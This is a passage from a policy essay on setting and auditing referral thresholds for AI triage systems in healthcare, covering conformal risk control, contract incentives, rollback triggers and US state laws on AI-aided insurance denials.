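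A floor on sensitivity should therefore be based on the same tradeoff between missed cases and unnecessary referrals as the threshold. The floor is still useful because the threshold depends on accurate risk scores. If the rule is to refer everyone with a risk above 1%, a sick patient scored at 0.2% won't be referred, but will count as a missed case when sensitivity is checked against the floor. Emergencies need a separate floor, because a system could otherwise meet the overall one by finding all the mild cases while missing emergencies.

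### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a method for turning a limit on errors into a threshold. The service collects cases that experts have judged to need referral, leaving out any that the developer used for training, and runs the system on them to get a score for each. It then lowers the threshold until

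(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of these cases, m is the number the system misses, and α is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 200 cases and a 5% limit, (m + 1)/201 must not exceed 0.05, so the system may miss at most nine. The service would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 200 scores.

The extra one in each number stands for the next patient who needs the expert. If she is like the other 200, her score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, and the system misses her only if she is among the bottom ten. The chance of that is 10/201, or just under 5%. This holds even for a poor model, which will end up with a low threshold and refer nearly everyone. As *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) points out, a limit on the miss rate also sets a minimum sensitivity, here 95%.

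However, the 5% is an average over all the sets of 200 cases that the service might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between 2.4% and 8.3%, with about a 45% chance of being above 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that it misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the software missed 9.87% on average, but this typically varied by about one percentage point either way.

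A commissioner who wants to be 95% sure of meeting the limit needs a stricter rule. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes one by Tong and colleagues, which also uses the ranked scores of one class of cases but keeps the error rate below the limit with high probability. With 200 labelled cases and a 5% limit, the system could miss at most four of them. With 2,000 it could miss about 83, compared with 99 under the looser rule, so the stricter rule becomes relatively less restrictive as labelled cases accumulate.

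Collecting even 200 cases that need the expert is hard when only 2% of contacts do. As with inserted test cases, these cases shouldn't come only from patients the system already refers. With a 5% limit, the method needs at least 19 cases. If there are only 18, missing none still gives 1/19, which is above 5%, so the system has to refer everyone.

The limit must also apply to the right error. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom had died within two years. The system could "release" patients it considered low-risk, meaning that no human reviewed them. With a single 10% error limit for all patients together, adjusting the scores to the local death rate cut the share of patients going to human review from 100% to 42.5%, but the system released 39% of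 those who died. The overall measure of reliability fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%.

When the researchers set a separate limit for the patients who died, the system released only 1.7% of them, but it sent 95.6% of all patients to review. There were usually too few deaths in the data to support a higher threshold. This is one small set of old records, so the percentages won't apply elsewhere. The problem would be worse in the running example, because if only 2% of contacts need the expert, a system can be wrong about every one of them and still meet a 10% limit on errors overall.

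### When the case mix changes

The guarantee assumes that future patients who need the expert resemble those in the labelled set, so it can fail if such patients start to have different problems. Extra trivial requests don't affect it, because the calculation uses only patients who need the expert.

Suppose the system misses 2% of the people who need the expert for a sudden illness and 17% of those who need the expert for a slow one. If 80% of these people have sudden illnesses, it misses 5% overall. If that share falls to 50%, it misses 9.5%, even though the software hasn't changed.

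If a service's operators know how the mix of cases has changed, they can give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. In this example, each slow illness in the labelled set would count 2.5 times. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with this weighting. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the method to services that keep updating the threshold as labelled cases accumulate, but it also assumes that the operators know the right weights.

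Weighting doesn't help if the same symptoms start to mean something different. A patient who lost her sense of smell in the autumn of 2019 probably had a cold, but a patient with the same symptom the following April may well have had COVID-19. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) makes this point about medical scans, and adds that guarantees can weaken for particular subgroups. Correcting for a change in what symptoms mean requires newly labelled cases.

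Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest calculating a threshold for each subgroup and applying the most cautious one to everybody. This protects every group but refers more people than necessary from most of them. Separate thresholds would avoid that, if the service has enough labelled cases from each group.

### Other changes to the design

A lower threshold won't catch patients the system is confidently wrong about, and it won't create more appointments. Other design changes can help with both problems, though each can fail in its own way.

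The system should estimate need in one step and allocate appointments in another, and keep a record of both. Suppose it estimates that 4,500 people need an expert when there are slots for 3,000. If it raises its threshold to fit, the records will show that only 3,000 people needed an expert. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, they will show 1,500 people waiting, and a manager can use that number to argue for more staff. The service can still decide who goes first. But if staff have a target for the length of the queue, the easiest way to meet it is to record less need. Some patients may also never reach the front of the queue, so a case that no expert sees in the time its urgency allows should count as not referred.

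Fixed danger-sign rules refer every patient who reports, for example, a headache that came on within seconds, whatever score the system gives them. These rules are the best protection against confident mistakes. It is safer to run them outside the language model, given that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared in one scenario when researchers added normal test results. But a rule can't respond to a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned, so the system has to ask about it. The rules also cover only dangers somebody has thought of, and they tend to accumulate because few people want to be responsible for removing one.

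A service can check each rule against its referral threshold. If a rule adds 200 referrals and eight of those people needed the expert, 4% of the added referrals were needed, which is worthwhile even when experts are scarce. If only one person did, the service should probably drop the rule, unless missing the illness it targets does much more harm than the average miss.

Referring a small random share of the remaining cases lets the system keep learning about cases it would otherwise get no more data on, such as the callers whose risk it estimated at zero after ten uneventful referrals. It directly helps very few patients. If the service refers 2% of the 8,000 cases it would otherwise hold back, it uses 160 appointments to find, on average, less than one of the 40 misses. The experts shouldn't know which patients the system chose at random, or they will expect to find nothing wrong.

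Sending repeat contacts to a person responds to the warning sign that NHS 111 overlooked in Yorkshire. The service has to link its records, or a patient who tries the app, the phone line and a pharmacy will look like three new patients. This approach also can't help people who give up after the first attempt, or whose illness is too urgent to wait for a second.

Patients who can easily reach a person can overrule the system themselves. An operator can prevent this by hiding the option behind several menus, so the commissioner should find out how many people look for it and how many get through. Even a well-designed route favours people who are confident enough to disagree. Patients and providers appealed only 18% of nursing-facility denials, although nearly all those appeals succeeded. The route can also return much of the load to the experts. If a quarter of the 8,000 people use it, the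 saving falls from 80% to 60%.

Everyone the system doesn't refer should at least be told when to come back. "Call again if you can't keep fluids down, or if you're no better by Thursday" is more useful than "seek help if you are concerned". This works for illnesses that get noticeably worse over hours or days, but someone with a slow-growing cancer may feel no different in that time. It also makes the patient responsible for catching the system's mistake, so an audit should still count a wrong decision not to refer as a miss, even if the patient comes back.

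### Writing the contract

The operator controls the software, so the contract should make the right threshold the most profitable one. The invented company earned £60 for each avoided referral and bore half the loss from each miss, so a referral cost it £100 (£40 plus the £60 it didn't earn) and a miss cost it £2,000. Its most profitable threshold was therefore 5%, when the right one was 1%. The commissioner could instead pay it a fixed fee per contact, and charge it £40 for each referral and £4,000 for each missed case. Its most profitable threshold would then be £40/£4,000, or 1%. If experts became scarce, the commissioner could raise the referral charge to £120, which would move the threshold to 3%. The commissioner shouldn't charge for misses alone, because the company would then do best by referring everyone.

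In practice, the commissioner can charge only for the misses that an audit finds. If auditors read 600 of the 8,000 non-referred cases, they will find 7.5% of the misses on average, so the charge for each one has to be about £53,000 (£4,000/0.075). With 40 misses, the bill would average £160,000. But the audit might find only one miss or as many as six, so the bill could range from £53,000 to £320,000 by chance. A small company would raise its fee to cover that risk and might dispute every miss. Averaging over several audits or capping the bill would make it steadier, but a company that reached the cap would pay nothing for further misses.

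Small penalties won't work if the reward for not referring remains. WISeR keeps that reward, and its quality adjustment reduces a contractor's payment by at most 10%. The commissioner should also ask how the operator pays its own staff. Washington, D.C., law bars doctors who deny requests on insurers' behalf from receiving any financial incentive based on the number of denials. But it allows "medically appropriate performance standards", and a standard that rewarded doctors for agreeing with the software could bring back the pressure to deny requests.

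Someone other than the operator should define need, draw the audit sample and choose the experts. Otherwise the operator could leave out abandoned contacts or pick lenient reviewers. A commissioner that has already announced the savings isn't neutral either, so the auditor should have the right to publish the results directly. Late answers should count as failures too. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have described the WISeR pilot as "horrendous" and full of red tape.

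The contract should also state which audit result will trigger a rollback to an earlier version of the system. Suppose the service has 10,000 contacts a quarter and refers 4,500. With a 95% floor, it may miss at most ten people among the other 5,500. Auditors read 600 of those cases each quarter, and finding four misses triggers a rollback. A system that only just met the floor would trigger one by chance in about 2% of quarters. A system that missed 40 people a quarter would trigger one about 65% of the time in one quarter and 88% of the time within two. It could miss 80 people in those two quarters, so one very serious miss or an unexplained fall in referrals should lead to an extra audit sooner.

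Checking every week against the same trigger would produce more false alarms, because each check is another chance for random variation to set it off. Statistical methods exist for continuous checking, but the task is harder when the case mix is also changing in unknown ways. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that the guarantees of earlier methods for changing data generally hold only in the long run or with some slack.

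The service also needs a fallback. If it switches the system off, 10,000 contacts will reach experts who were expecting 4,500, and some of those experts may have left by then. It could more realistically return to the last version that passed an audit, or lower the threshold. Insurers have an easier fallback because they can approve every request until the software is fixed, as Ohio's WISeR contractor said it would.

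### Legal duties of human review

An insurer that runs its own system has no outside commissioner to impose these terms, so patients depend on the law. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, sets out the rules for Medicare Advantage in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Insurers can't decide whether care is medically necessary using software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, requires the reviewer to have a current licence, relevant expertise and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. National Law Review's *CMS Issues Guidance on Usage of AI in Making Coverage Determinations* (2024) reports that guidance from February 2024 allows an algorithm to assist but leaves the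 insurer responsible for it.

The federal government has since added little. Its April 2025 rule left out a proposed ban on discrimination by insurers' AI (Patil and Graham, *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*). The stated aims of CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) concern quality ratings and enrolment. In November 2026, CMS proposed basing those ratings on 15 measures instead of 43 and making bonuses harder to earn (Bettelheim and Owens, *Trump admin unveils Medicare Advantage overhaul*, 2026). If one of the 15 were the share of denials that an independent audit found to be wrong, insurers would have a financial reason to avoid wrong denials, including those nobody appeals.

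States have done more. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. KFF notes that the state also requires insurers to assess and revise their AI tools periodically. By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights, and *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) lists seven passed this year. The laws differ in how much the human reviewer must do. The examples below come from Becker's, the American Medical Association, RISE's *AI health insurance laws* and National Law Review.

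| State | Main requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Nebraska | AI can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care |
| Alabama | AI can't decide alone, and decisions must reflect the patient's circumstances |
| Arizona | The medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgment |
| Texas | Software can't make a denial "wholly or partly" |
| Washington | A licensed professional must evaluate the specific clinical issues, and insurers must report each year on AI-aided denials |
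| Utah (from 2027) | Insurers must publish approval and denial statistics and disclose their use of AI |

Summaries can make these laws sound stricter than they are. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes Arizona's law as one of four from 2025 that prohibit insurers from using AI to deny care. According to the AMA, earlier drafts focused on AI, but the final law requires only the medical director's individual review.

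A ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a denial is the weakest kind of restriction. If a doctor signs each denial in 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, an insurer could argue that the software didn't decide alone. A requirement that the doctor evaluate the clinical issues is harder to satisfy with a quick signature. It can protect patients even if the doctor never disagrees with the software, because each denial then costs the insurer money. If the doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, so the insurer gains from reviewing a request only if it expects to save more than that. A 1.2-second review costs five cents, so regulators need to see the review times.

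The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement at the complaint stage. A platform can remove a post or leave it up without anyone looking at it, but users can complain free of charge, including those who reported a post that stayed up. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't decide them solely by automated means. Supervision may not require a person to read every complaint, but reading them all would be feasible. Users appealed 165 million decisions over two years, or about 226,000 a day. At a minute each, reading them would take about 3,800 hours a day across all platforms, and TikTok alone has 3,738 moderators for the EU.

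These duties all depend on a refusal or a complaint. When a triage app tells a patient to stay at home, there is neither, so rules of this kind would not help the people most at risk from under-referral in health triage. A duty to audit non-referred cases would help them.

### Whether the rules work

There is little evidence that these rules have reduced wrong decisions. The main Medicare Advantage rules took effect in January 2024, but that June UnitedHealthcare was still denying requests for nursing facilities at about the same rate as in 2022. Six months is a short time, and the rate might have risen further without the rules, but it had not fallen back to its 2019 level.

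No published study seems to have compared wrongful denials before and after a state law. The reports that Washington requires and the statistics that Utah will require may make such a study possible. Researchers would still need to read a sample of the files, since a fall in denials doesn't show whether the remaining denials are right.

Many patients also aren't covered by state laws. KFF explains that federal law generally exempts employers' self-insured plans from state laws, and these plans cover most workers insured through their job. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* puts the number of people outside state law at 156 million, but that seems to be everyone with employer coverage, including people in plans that states do regulate. It also reports that large insurers can easily absorb state fines. InsuranceNewsNet says Arizona,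 Michigan and Pennsylvania have given regulators more direct access to information about denials. This is promising because it doesn't rely on patients to appeal.

The state laws may not last. The Trump administration wants Congress to override those it considers "cumbersome", and an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge some of them in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state laws by itself. General federal law has had some effect. In a case KFF describes, the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without individual review. The company settled, and a fund will compensate the people whose claims it improperly denied.

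Human reviewers may also have legal reasons to agree with the software. Bettelheim and Owens describe mock malpractice trials in which a radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain. Jurors sided with the patient more often when AI had flagged the bleed (72.9% of the time) than when it had missed the bleed too. A doctor therefore takes a legal risk by rejecting the software's advice to refer, but has some protection when accepting its advice not to refer. That could make human review least effective at catching the cases the software misses. Fewer jurors blamed the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, which is another reason to publish it.

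### When more referrals would swamp the experts

The main objection to a sensitivity floor is that extra referrals can delay care for the sickest patients. Suppose the 10,000 contacts arrive over 20 working days and the experts can see 160 people a day. With 4,500 referrals, 225 people a day join the queue, and after 20 days 1,300 are waiting. If the experts see them in order of arrival, a seriously ill patient referred then will wait about eight days. With 2,000 referrals, the experts would have seen her at once. The lower threshold would then harm some patients who would have been referred under the old one too.

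If the experts see the highest-risk patients first, the extra referrals do much less harm. The 3,200 people they have time to see would include at least the 180 found by referring 3,000. But most of the 12 additional people found by referring 4,500 have low scores, so they would be at the back of the queue and might never see an expert, even though referring them would let the service meet its floor.

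So the objection is correct if capacity is fixed and there is no way to check the extra cases that takes less expert time, but often there is. Suppose a nurse phones the 1,500 extra people for five minutes each and passes on 200 of them, including ten of the 12 who need the expert. The experts then see 3,200 people, which is their full capacity, and sensitivity is 190 out of 200, or 95%. The calls take 125 hours, roughly what one nurse works over the 20 days. If no nurse is available, the commissioner should lower the floor, publish the new figure and raise it again as staff arrive. England's bowel screening programme is similarly lowering its cut-off, and so referring more people, as it recruits.

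An operator that makes this objection should have to show waiting times by urgency and the number of unused appointments. If experts have free slots while the system is turning away people with a 2% risk, the threshold is too high.
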